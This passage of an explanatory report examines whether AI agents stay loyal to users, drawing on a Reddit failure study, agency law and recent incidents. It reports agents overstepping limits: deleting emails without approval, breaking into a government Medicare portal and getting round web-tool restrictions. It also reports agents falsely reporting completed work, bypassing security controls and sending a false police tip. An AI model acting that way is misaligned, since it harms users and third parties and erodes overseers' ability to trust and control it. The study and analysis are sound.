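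The user normally can't read that prompt. The company's software adds it to her request and sends both to the model, while the app shows her only the conversation. She could ask the agent whether it has a sponsor, but the same hidden instructions may shape the answer. Publishing the prompt would help, but it wouldn't show the effects of training or any filters on the model's output. Cheong and colleagues stress that users can neither observe nor change these layers of control.

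### The duty of loyalty proposed at Stanford

In their brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the user's interests first. It would fall on the companies that develop and deploy agents, not on the software. They derive four obligations from it:

1. Disclose commercial ties, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent.
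2. Don't steer users towards the company's own products or its partners' in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
4. Get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

They don't think disclosure is enough, because it works only if the user has the time and skill to evaluate it and can go elsewhere. A customer who learns that a $1,300 flight is sponsored, but not that a $600 flight is available, still can't tell what the sponsorship costs her.

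The second obligation goes further, and regulators could test it by running something like the flight experiment on a real product. They would have to decide what counts as "materially" worse. Doubling the fare surely does, but a sponsored flight that costs $10 more and arrives earlier is harder to judge. The brief also proposes starting with sectors that already have such duties, like health care and finance, so its own example, an agent that books an overpriced partner hotel, might not be covered at first.

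Lawsuits alone wouldn't enforce the duty, because users rarely notice steering and usually lose little each time. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They also want a privacy law that limits agents to the data a task requires and covers the transfer of data between services by agents.

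Finally, they propose digital identifiers that would let a bank or shop verify who the user is, which company controls the agent and what the user has authorised it to do. Senator Warner's bill would have NIST develop a standard for such identifiers, but wouldn't make companies adopt it. The brief suggests requiring companies to comply with the standard before they can register an agent with the FTC. Identifiers that help a bank recognise an agent wouldn't by themselves help the agent recognise its owner, which was the weakness in the Discord experiment.

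### Running the agent at home

Users who don't want a company to control their agent can run one themselves. OpenClaw, for example, keeps its standing instructions in files that the owner can read and edit, which removes the booking company's hidden prompt but not other kinds of influence.

| Source of trouble | Agent on the user's own computer | Agent hosted by a company |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden standing instructions | The owner can read and change the agent's instruction files | The user usually can't see them |
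| Filters on the model's answers | Remain if a company hosts the model | Remain |
| Biases from training | Remain | Remain |
| Text from strangers and sellers | Remains | Remains, though the company may add defences |
| Access to private files | Everything on the computer by default, with OpenClaw | Usually only what the user connects or uploads |

Most people who run OpenClaw still send its requests to a model on a company's servers. One agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues used Kimi K2.5, a model hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When a researcher asked about the jailing of the Hong Kong media owner Jimmy Lai, the answer broke off with "unknown error". The agent's owner had chosen its instructions and tools but could not control the interruption.

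Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so an owner with powerful enough hardware could run it herself and avoid any filter on Moonshot's servers. It would be harder for her to remove what the model had learned in training. The open-weight models that Maier and colleagues tested also had little resistance to a sponsorship cue, so a downloaded add-on containing one might work just as well on her own machine.

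Local control can even make a mistake more harmful, because OpenClaw on a personal computer can by default reach all the files and saved credentials on it. Shapira and colleagues avoided this by using separate machines, which let an owner keep control of the instructions and choose which accounts to connect. This is probably safer, but it didn't protect the 124 emails, because they were in a mailbox the agent needed for its work.

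## Reports of agents exceeding their authority

In most tests of loyalty, researchers set up a conflict for the agent. Reports from everyday use and from companies' own records show what agents do when nobody has set one up, but they include only problems that someone noticed and chose to report.

### Complaints in 163,487 Reddit posts

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues collected 163,487 posts by 82,951 people in eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "agentic delegation failures", in which an agent acts for a user but doesn't do the task the way the user expected. The term covers an agent that repairs a program but also rewrites a file nobody mentioned. It doesn't cover an agent that tries to repair the program and can't, because that agent merely lacks the ability.

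The researchers read posts until they had 120 that described such a failure, and sorted the failures into kinds. They then had a language model search larger samples for kinds they had missed, which added six, for a total of 23. The model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts (2.7%), as some posts described several. The table shows ten of the 23 kinds.

| Kind of failure | Share of the 6,623 failures | Example |
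|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | Got stuck in a loop and apologised 64 times |
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Ignored "ask before editing" |
| Departing from the expected procedure | 11.5% | Did something other than the plan the user had approved |
| Falsely reporting what it had done | 10.3% | Reported that it had updated 15 files when it had updated 14 |
| Using far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% | Called a language model 50 times for a job that a simple lookup could do |
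| Acting outside the task | 7.5% | Edited other folders when the user had named only one |
| Taking a serious step without asking | 4.2% | Deleted files |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Gave out customers' names and reservation times |
| Getting round a security control | 1.3% | Removed a lock file |
| Asking when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% | Wanted confirmation after the user had told it to proceed |

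The share of these failures that exceed the agent's authority depends on the definition. It is about 14% if only acting outside the task, acting without asking and three rarer kinds of failure count. But breaking an instruction can also exceed the agent's authority, since a user who writes "ask before editing" has withheld permission to edit. If every broken instruction and every departure from the expected procedure counted, the share would be about 39%.

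Complaints that an agent failed to ask permission outnumber complaints that it asked too often by more than three to one. There is also evidence that programmers find approval prompts tiresome, but people probably post less about a minor nuisance than about a deleted folder, and they can often switch the prompts off.

False reports are a particular problem because they undermine the user's attempts to check the agent's work. In one scenario that Mittal and colleagues based on the posts, an agent reports that it has created a document and updated three others, but the new document is empty and the other three haven't changed. A user who relied on the report would think the work was finished. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one employee similarly trusted a false log entry.

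Two researchers labelled 95 posts by hand to check the model's labels. About 95% of the model's failure labels were correct, but it had identified only about 66% of the failures the researchers found. Most of the 95 posts were ones the model had already flagged, so it may have missed a larger share of the failures in the whole collection.

Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions, plans and procedures fell from 31% of complaints to 21%, while the share for wasted resources and for stopping too late or too early grew. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now give them longer tasks. That is plausible, but one category's share can also fall just because complaints in another category increased.

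### What experienced users recognised

These percentages don't measure how often agents fail. Nobody knows how many tasks people gave their agents, and users whose agents worked as expected have little reason to post about it. The 2.7% doesn't measure this either, because the collection also includes questions, tips and product news. Most of the posts came from communities about programming or running models at home, so they provide little evidence about agents that book flights.

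In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 73 people who often used agents, nearly half of them software engineers. They first asked each person to describe a time an agent had failed to meet their expectations. Only 36 described a specific event that counted as a delegation failure, and these events covered 14 of the 23 kinds.

Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the kinds and said whether they had experienced each one. At least one participant recognised every kind.

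| Kind of failure | Share of failures on Reddit | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flattering the user or apologising too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Getting round a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |

The researchers ranked the 23 kinds by Reddit posts, by unaided memory and by recognised experience, and found almost no relationship between the third ranking and either of the others. The ranking by recognised experience had a correlation of 0.03 with the Reddit ranking and −0.06 with the memory ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Excessive flattery was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who read about it, but nobody in the study had mentioned it beforehand.

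Recognised experience is a better guide to what users encounter, but it doesn't measure how often failures happen either, because someone who has seen a failure once gives the same answer as someone who sees it every day. Only 14 to 17 people judged each kind of failure, and they could not report failures they hadn't noticed. This probably affects some kinds more than others, because excessive flattery is visible in the chat, while an agent that skips a security check may leave no sign of it there.

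Participants also rated the severity of each failure from 1 to 5. They rated getting round a security control (4.2) and exposing information (4.1) as the most severe, while asking too often scored only 1.9. Across the 23 kinds of failure, participants generally considered the more severe ones harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing.

This pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on users to supervise agents, but it partly reflects what people imagine. Most of those who rated the two most severe kinds of failure had never experienced them. People who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice. A failure may also seem more serious because it would be hard to notice. The ratings are therefore better evidence of what users fear they would miss than of what they do miss. However, experiments with agents' plans and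 programs have found that people miss a great deal.

Participants who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate again than those who had only read about one. This partly supports the Blackbox survey, in which few people said they would give up an agent after an imagined booking mistake. However, Mittal and colleagues recruited frequent users, so their sample left out anyone who had abandoned agents after a serious failure. Many of the failures were also easy to fix. One participant discarded the changes an agent had made outside the task and redid the work by hand, but rated the failure as only slightly serious.

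Participants most often said that in future they would change the agent's instructions (36%). People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards clearer instructions and checking by hand.

Mittal and colleagues also found that the failures people encounter most often tend to be the least researched. Several lines of research address agents that expose information, a failure only one participant in 14 had experienced, but very little addresses agents that keep running without making progress. The researchers acknowledge that some of this imbalance is reasonable, because a leak can do far more harm than lost time.

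### Three incidents

Individual incidents give more detail than a count of posts. The table compares, on the same points, one case from personal use and two from companies' work with their own models.

| | Email inbox, February 2026 | Medicare portal, June 2026 | Police tip, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For whom was the agent acting? | Summer Yue, its user and owner | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What had it been allowed to do? | Suggest emails to archive or delete, then wait | Research medical spending | Invent tasks on random web pages and carry them out |
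| What did it do? | Deleted emails without waiting | Broke into a government website | Sent police a false tip about a murder |
| Who found out, and when? | Yue, while it was happening | OpenAI by August 12; the agency on September 11 | Anthropic, which told the police on October 7 |
| Who answered for it? | Only Yue | OpenAI apologised and faced a parliamentary inquiry | Anthropic told the police and said it was changing its training |

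#### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had used OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble before she connected it to her main inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

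Accounts differ on how many emails were lost. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's list of incidents, puts the number at "hundreds". The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* mentions only an attempt to delete emails. Yue's own description of watching the agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox suggests that it succeeded.

Yue suspected that the size of the inbox was to blame. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software compresses earlier text when a long session reaches that limit. This can remove an instruction such as "wait for my approval", and the agent then carries on without it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also quotes her as saying that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but might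 have missed one, so the cause remains uncertain.

Whatever the cause, the case shows that an instruction is a weak way to limit an agent. A credential that let the agent read emails but not delete them would have protected the inbox even if the agent had lost the instruction. Yue was watching the agent and tried to step in, but that works only if the user can reach a stop button in time and the button doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

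The weeks of success on the test inbox were poor evidence of what would happen on the real one. If Yue is right about the cause, the test inbox was too small to fill the model's memory, so the problem could not have appeared there.

#### The Medicare portal

OpenAI trained and owned the agent that broke into the Australian website, and gave it the task of researching medical spending, with no customer involved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

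The portal lets the public request reports. OpenAI told the agency by email that its model had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through this public page, without a password. The model read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, or had deleted anything.

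It took three months for the breach to reach the top of the Australian government, as documents released by parliament show:

- June 19, Australian time: the agent breaks into the portal.
- August 12: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review covering billions of runs.
- September 10: OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
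- September 11: the agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- September 15: they confirm that the weakness is real.
- About September 19: the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach.

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took up to eight weeks to find the breach and about four more to report it, through a channel meant for the general public. But Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, which had caused it, and the government then took nine more days to inform its own senior officials.

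In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6 and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), conceded that OpenAI had botched its handling of the incident. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was absent.

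OpenAI apologised for the breach, but whether it had broken the law was harder to establish. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted an inquiry to examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government also commissioned PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which used the breach to examine whether Australia was ready for AI risks in general. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) explains that these include considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, and options for a new "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown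 after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

A reporting deadline would address the delay between August 12 and September 10, but it wouldn't have helped between June and August, because the company hadn't yet noticed the breach.

#### The false police tip

On July 18, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was the police form.

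It is debatable whether Claude exceeded its authority. The task told it to do something on the page, and sending the form literally met that instruction. But a person with the same instructions would surely have seen that a murder inquiry should not be used for practice. In the cases of the student's email and the connecting flight, the instructions, read literally, also permitted what the agent did. Those instructions at least described what the user wanted done, whereas Anthropic had left the choice of task to the model and the choice of page to chance.

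Philadelphia police did not know that Claude had sent a false tip to their unsolved murder website until Anthropic notified them on October 7, nearly 12 weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). They found the tip in the website's records, labeled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The harm was slight because the spam filter caught the tip. The police responded that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

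Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company notified the police, sorts these actions into four kinds. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact, informed each agency and briefed the White House.

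### Company tests and personal use

A customer's agent might not behave as the agents did in the two company cases. OpenAI's agent lacked the safeguards of a public product, and few customers would send an agent to random web pages and tell it to find something to do there. Companies also run their models on an enormous scale, so they will see rare events that an individual user might never encounter.

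The agents' tasks were often ordinary. The Medicare agent was researching medical spending, which a customer might well request, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. A summary of Anthropic's report, posted on a Korean developers' forum as *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), says the cases it describes in detail arose during work such as web searches, scientific analysis and form-filling. According to the summary, Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of what Claude could do might have prevented some of them. Anthropic also accepts that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it can't rely on clear instructions alone.

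Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task, instead of stopping. The Medicare breach fits this description, since the agent tried a second government website after the first kept it out. The police tip fits less well, because there is no sign that anything blocked Claude. An instruction lost from memory would be a different kind of fault. Training a model to stop at obstacles might therefore have prevented the Medicare breach but not the other two incidents.

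The cases also differ in who was at risk. Yue had chosen to use OpenClaw and had accepted some risk to her own emails, while Services Australia and the Philadelphia police had not agreed to any risk. Third parties can't set an agent's spending limit or read its approval prompts, and may not know that an agent was involved. Liability law determines whether they can make anyone pay for harm.

One advantage of learning from company tests is that companies keep records they can search later. OpenAI discovered the breach this way, and without Anthropic's disclosure the police tip would presumably have stayed in a spam folder. Someone who runs an agent at home has no security team to check its logs. If the agent deletes an old email that she doesn't miss for a year, she may never connect the loss with the agent.

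### What a case can establish

A single well-documented incident is enough to disprove a general claim. The Medicare breach showed that an agent can break into a computer system without being asked to attack anything, and the incident with Yue's inbox showed that an agent can fail to wait even when told to. Incidents can also reveal which safeguard failed and how long it took anyone to notice, which surveys can't.

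These reports can't show how often agents exceed their authority, or which company's agents are safest. A company that searches its records and publishes the results will seem to have more incidents than one that does neither. News coverage adds another bias, because it depends partly on who was affected. Fortune (2026) calls Yue the most talked-about person at Meta for one day in February, largely because she was an expert on controlling AI who had lost control of her agent. An accountant who lost 200 emails the same way might have posted about it on Reddit or told nobody.

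Searching complete records reduces this bias, but it doesn't produce a simple failure rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did. The search took place after Claude was found to have broken into real systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four break-ins that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

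Four break-ins in 481 million transcripts would be a misleading rate, because in many of those transcripts the model may have had no way to reach an outside system. The search was also limited to serious break-ins, not every action beyond what someone had allowed. The milder cases that Anthropic published a month later show how much such a search can leave out. Searches can also miss serious break-ins, as Anthropic's earlier scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts did when it found three of the four but overlooked the set of records that contained the fourth.

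To estimate how often agents exceed their authority, researchers would need to take a random sample of tasks from ordinary use and compare what each agent did with what its user had allowed. Providers hold many of the records, but these contain only what the user typed, so researchers would also have to ask users what they had allowed.

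## How the law of agency fits AI agents

To judge whether an AI agent exceeded its authority, someone has to decide what its user had allowed. Courts have long made the same judgement about brokers, lawyers and employees under a body of rules called the law of agency. In the United States, most of these rules come from state court decisions, and no single statute contains them. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors, organized the rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). The Restatement isn't binding, but courts widely rely on it.

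The rules are easier to follow when the agent is human. Suppose a traveller asks her assistant to book a flight for at most $400, and he buys a non-refundable ticket for $900.

### From assent to a binding purchase

Agency begins when the principal shows that she wants the agent to act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees. They don't have to sign anything or use the word "agency". Control means that the principal may give instructions, assess the work and end the arrangement. This control is never complete because, in the Restatement's words, "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands."

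An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what she has said and done. This includes implied authority over details she left out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, by the legal scholar Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl, gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. He probably had authority to do so, because the boss stressed the urgency and set no price limit. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, consider a similar errand with a $100 limit. An assistant who spent $150 on it might have to pay the extra $50 himself.

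The traveller's assistant clearly had no actual authority to spend $900. The student who told OpenClaw to send an email, and then wished it had shown him the draft first, would be in a weaker position, because a human assistant given the same instruction would have had authority to send it. A principal who grants wide discretion is bound by the agent's reasonable acts, even if she later regrets granting it.

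Apparent authority protects the third party. It exists when the third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent has authority. If the traveller had told the airline that her assistant books all her flights, and had mentioned the $400 limit only to him, the airline could probably hold her to the $900 ticket. The assistant's own claim to have authority would not be enough.

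Ratification lets the principal accept an unauthorised act afterwards, either by saying so or by conduct such as taking the flight. She has to know the important facts and accept the whole deal, so she can't keep the seat and refuse to pay for it. Ratifying the act doesn't always excuse the agent. If she keeps the ticket only to limit her loss, she may still have a claim against the assistant.

If the assistant had neither kind of authority and the traveller doesn't ratify, she owes the airline nothing. The airline can then usually hold the assistant liable, because a person who claims to act for someone else implicitly promises that he has the power to do so.

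### What a legal agent owes

An agent also owes the principal fiduciary duties. Four of them matter most for AI agents.

| Duty | What it requires | When booking a flight |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit and take no hidden profit | Don't pick an airline because it pays a secret commission |
| Disclosure | Tell the principal facts she would want to know | Mention that the ticket is non-refundable |
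| Care | Work with the competence normal for such agents | Check the date before paying |
| Obedience | Stay within actual authority and follow lawful instructions | Don't spend more than $400 |

An agent's duty of loyalty applies even when the principal pays no more than she expected. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets and finds them for $9,000. He may not keep the difference. The principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but only after the agent has told her the facts that would affect her judgement, and only for a particular transaction or type of transaction. An agent who breaks these duties may have to compensate her, hand over his profit and give up his pay.

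### The case for borrowing these rules

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that AI agents raise problems that agency law has long dealt with. One is that the agent has information the principal lacks. A business can't easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, and it may not be able to tell afterwards whether the assistant did it well. Human agents have the same advantage over their principals, which is why agency law imposes a duty of disclosure on them.

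Agents need some discretion to be useful. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, once proposed testing an AI system by asking it to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Kolt points out that this instruction doesn't specify which website to use, which customers to target or how to market to them. A user who spelled all this out would gain much less from delegating. Agency law requires the agent to interpret what the principal wants reasonably, and sometimes to ask her. Kolt suggests training AI agents to remain uncertain about their users' goals, since such agents are more likely to ask.

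The duty of loyalty may be agency law's most useful idea for AI agents because it covers much of what instructions miss. A traveller can sign a payment instruction that states a price, a date and a refundable fare, but she is unlikely to add that the agent mustn't favour an airline that pays the agent's provider. A loyal agent wouldn't need that instruction. Kolt grants that AI agents show only limited signs of self-interest, but the companies that build them seek profit. He raises the idea of presuming an agent disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user.

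Agency law also covers delegation. A human agent may normally appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. He is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Some AI agents start other agents to handle parts of a task, and a user who has let one agent read her email has not necessarily agreed to let the others read it.

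Kolt analyses these problems mainly from the principal's side, while Desai and Riedl give more attention to the third party. If principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, sellers would stop dealing with agents, and nobody could delegate a purchase. The law therefore lets sellers rely on apparent authority. An agent who conceals that he has a principal, or doesn't identify her, also generally becomes a party to the contract himself. This gives agents a reason to disclose whom they represent, which lets the seller know whose ability to pay matters.

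Software can sometimes disclose the limits on an agent's authority better than people do. A human buyer can keep quiet about his $400 limit, but under AP2, Google's payment protocol, the airline checks the purchase against the limit the user signed. This would also affect apparent authority, since an airline that has read a $400 limit can't reasonably believe the agent may spend $900.

Desai and Riedl use the law of agency as a list of goals for designers, but they don't want courts to treat software as a legal agent. AI companies commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Desai and Riedl would add loyalty and disclosure. In one of their examples, a user wants a phonograph for under $450, and the agent buys one for $350 although another shop sells the identical model for $300. The agent may have chosen the more expensive shop because that shop opposes animal cruelty,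 which matches values from the agent's training, or because the agent's provider earns a commission there. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain what they are about to do before any step the user can't reverse, so that the user can add a limit they had forgotten.

### Duties that software may be unable to fulfil

Cheong and colleagues agree that delegating to an AI agent resembles delegating to a person, but they deny that the software can take on a legal agent's role. Their objection is partly about control. A trainer, a host, a developer and a user all shape what the agent does, so it is unclear whose assent and whose control should count. A firm can pressure a human agent, who still forms his own judgement, whereas a provider shapes how an AI agent reaches its decisions.

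This objection is weaker than it seems, because the Restatement requires a right of control but doesn't require that right to be exclusive. A lawyer has to follow her firm's policies and her profession's rules, yet she is still her client's agent. Similarly, a user who can instruct an AI agent and stop it has some of the control the law requires. But the client knows that the lawyer works for a firm, while the user usually can't see the instructions the developer has given the AI agent.

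The objection about duties is harder to answer. To meet a duty of disclosure, an agent must be able to report accurately on itself. Cheong and colleagues explain that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, and that its written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. One agent in the Discord experiment told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the text of the current session. An AI agent also can't reliably estimate what a job will cost. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which the same model, given the same programming task, used up to 30 times as much text on one run as on another, and users often pay by the amount of text.

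The duty of care is hard to apply to AI agents because they lack established professional standards. Courts can judge a surgeon or a broker against standards that licensing exams, malpractice cases and insurers have built up over decades. Benchmarks for AI agents rank models but don't establish what a careful agent would have done. AI agents also fail at the duty of obedience, both by missing lawful instructions and by carrying out harmful ones that they should refuse.

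Desai and Riedl are much more optimistic about disclosure. They think designers can require software to inform its user and leave it less room to disobey than a human has. Both views can be right if they concern different kinds of information. Ordinary code can record that the agent paid an airline $900 and send the user a receipt, whatever the model writes. But an explanation of why the agent chose that airline has to come from the model, and Desai and Riedl accept that it may be wrong. It therefore looks feasible now to require disclosure of an agent's actions, but not of its reasons.

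Cheong and colleagues also argue that sanctions can't work on software. Human agents fulfil their duties partly because they could otherwise lose money, clients or their freedom, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. Kolt agrees, and cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning against fixing this by programming software to care about its own resources. That would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to control. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which penalties wouldn't fix.

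These arguments rule out holding the software itself responsible, but a company has money and a reputation to lose. Cheong and colleagues expect that holding a company responsible will also be difficult, because a user may be unable to prove which of several companies caused the harm. They also doubt that courts can apply the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. That rule depends partly on whether the employee was doing the job or pursuing his own purposes, and software has none. But this might make the rule easier to apply, since a court could treat everything an AI agent does during a task as part of the job.

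### Developers as shadow principals

*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) focuses on the companies that design, build and market AI agents. Lee calls them shadow principals because they have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" on an agent that is supposedly acting for its user. In her view, current agency law can't deal adequately with these companies, and their presence undermines the law's goals. Cheong and colleagues start from similar facts and conclude that the doctrine can't simply carry over to AI agents, whereas Lee would keep its tools and adapt them.

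The Restatement's rules on hidden principals protect a seller who doesn't know about the principal, but a shadow principal's influence is hidden from the user. The rule on divided loyalty fits this problem better. It requires an agent who serves several principals with conflicting interests to get informed consent from all of them. If courts counted the developer as a second principal, someone would have to tell the user about the developer's influence and get her consent.

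Deciding how much to tell the user about the developer's influence would be difficult. Developers influence everything an agent does, and much of that influence is harmless or useful, such as training it to refuse to help with fraud. A notice covering all of it would be as long as the terms of service, which people already don't read. A workable rule would have to single out influence that benefits the developer and harms the user.

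### Binding the user without a legal agent

Calling software an "agent" conflates the question of whether the software's act binds the user with the question of whether anyone owes her loyalty. A court can decide whether the user is bound without finding that the software is a legal agent. Someone who types the wrong quantity into an online shop has still placed an order, even though her keyboard is not her agent. The Restatement likewise treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt points out that the passage applies only "at present" and cites a single article in support, and that scholars disagree about it.

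If an AI agent bought the $900 ticket, applying agency law would be better for the user and worse for the airline than treating the AI as a tool. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the purchase would count by default as the user's own. To avoid paying, she would have to rely on something else, such as a mistake that the airline should have noticed or a statute on online contracts. Under agency rules, the court would ask whether the airline had good reason to think that the agent could spend $900, and whether the user had later accepted the ticket. If neither was true, she wouldn't have to pay.

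Kolt describes the view that the case for agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar whom Kolt quotes, thinks nearly the opposite, because the hardest cases arise when software acts beyond the user's control, and agency law would release the principal from liability in those cases. Chesterman's worry seems more serious, because a seller can at least sue a human agent who exceeds his authority, but suing an AI agent would be pointless. Unless the law held the provider liable, the seller would bear the whole loss.

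Companies may also try to avoid liability by arguing that their software acts independently. Air Canada did so after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. A Canadian tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Desai and Riedl expect more companies to make this argument if the law starts to treat software as a person.

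A court could take a middle course and borrow only the test of authority. It would ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have thought the user had allowed, which doesn't require the software to believe anything. The user would probably have to accept a slightly expensive courier, but not something like the unrequested five-figure sponsorship at Davos. The seller could still rely on appearances that the user had created. If her agent logs into an airline's website with her password, it may look to the airline as if she bought the ticket herself.

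### The provider as the user's agent

This leaves open who owes the user loyalty. The provider may be her legal agent, with the software as its tool. The Restatement allows organisations to be agents, and a travel agency that books through a computer system is a familiar example. A company can consent to act for someone, and it has assets that a court can reach. This reading also avoids having to ask what software "knows", because the company knows which airlines pay it.

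Whether a provider has agreed to act on the user's behalf is debatable. An advertisement for an assistant that will book her travel suggests that it has, but the terms of service may deny it. Under the Restatement, neither is conclusive. Courts look at whether the provider in fact agreed to act for the user and under her control, whatever the two call the arrangement. So a company doesn't take on these duties merely by calling its product an agent, and a disclaimer may not free it from them.

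Cheong and colleagues recommend that companies state plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary and owes the user no loyalty, much as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. This would correct a false impression with little effort. But a client who learns that an adviser is only a broker can look for another who is a fiduciary. If every AI provider published the same disclaimer, users would have no fiduciary agent to switch to.

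The reading suits some products better than others. ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's servers and takes its instructions from the subscriber, so OpenAI looks somewhat like a travel agency. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home has a tool, and it is hard to say which company would be acting for her. An agent on a shop's website presumably acts for the shop. Desai and Riedl discuss an example from rules OpenAI published for its models in 2025, in which a shop's assistant is supposed to steer a customer who asks for a competitor's product back to the shop's own. They conclude that such an agent would legally represent the shop. The customer would be a third party, and the shop would owe her honesty but not loyalty.

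A provider with millions of customers would also face conflicts between their interests. Kolt imagines one customer's agent negotiating a price with another customer's agent when the same provider runs both. Law firms handle similar conflicts by getting consent, separating their staff or turning work away. A provider could at least keep one customer's lowest acceptable price from the other customer's agent.

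Cheong and colleagues warn that undivided loyalty could be dangerous if it led an agent to ignore safety rules for its user's sake. Agency law addresses part of this concern, because an agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions. Kolt goes further and wants AI agents to serve wider interests as well as the user's, since an agent perfectly loyal to a shopkeeper might still treat her customers unfairly. A provider can respect such limits without being disloyal if it is open about them, for example by having the agent say that it won't do a task rather than secretly choose a worse hotel.

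The table shows what each reading would require of a company. The last column applies each reading to the Stanford brief's example of an AI travel agent that books an overpriced partner hotel, assuming that the agent's provider earns a commission.

| Reading | What the company would have to do | The partner hotel |
|---|---|---|
| The software is the user's tool | Keep its contract and obey other laws | No breach of agency law |
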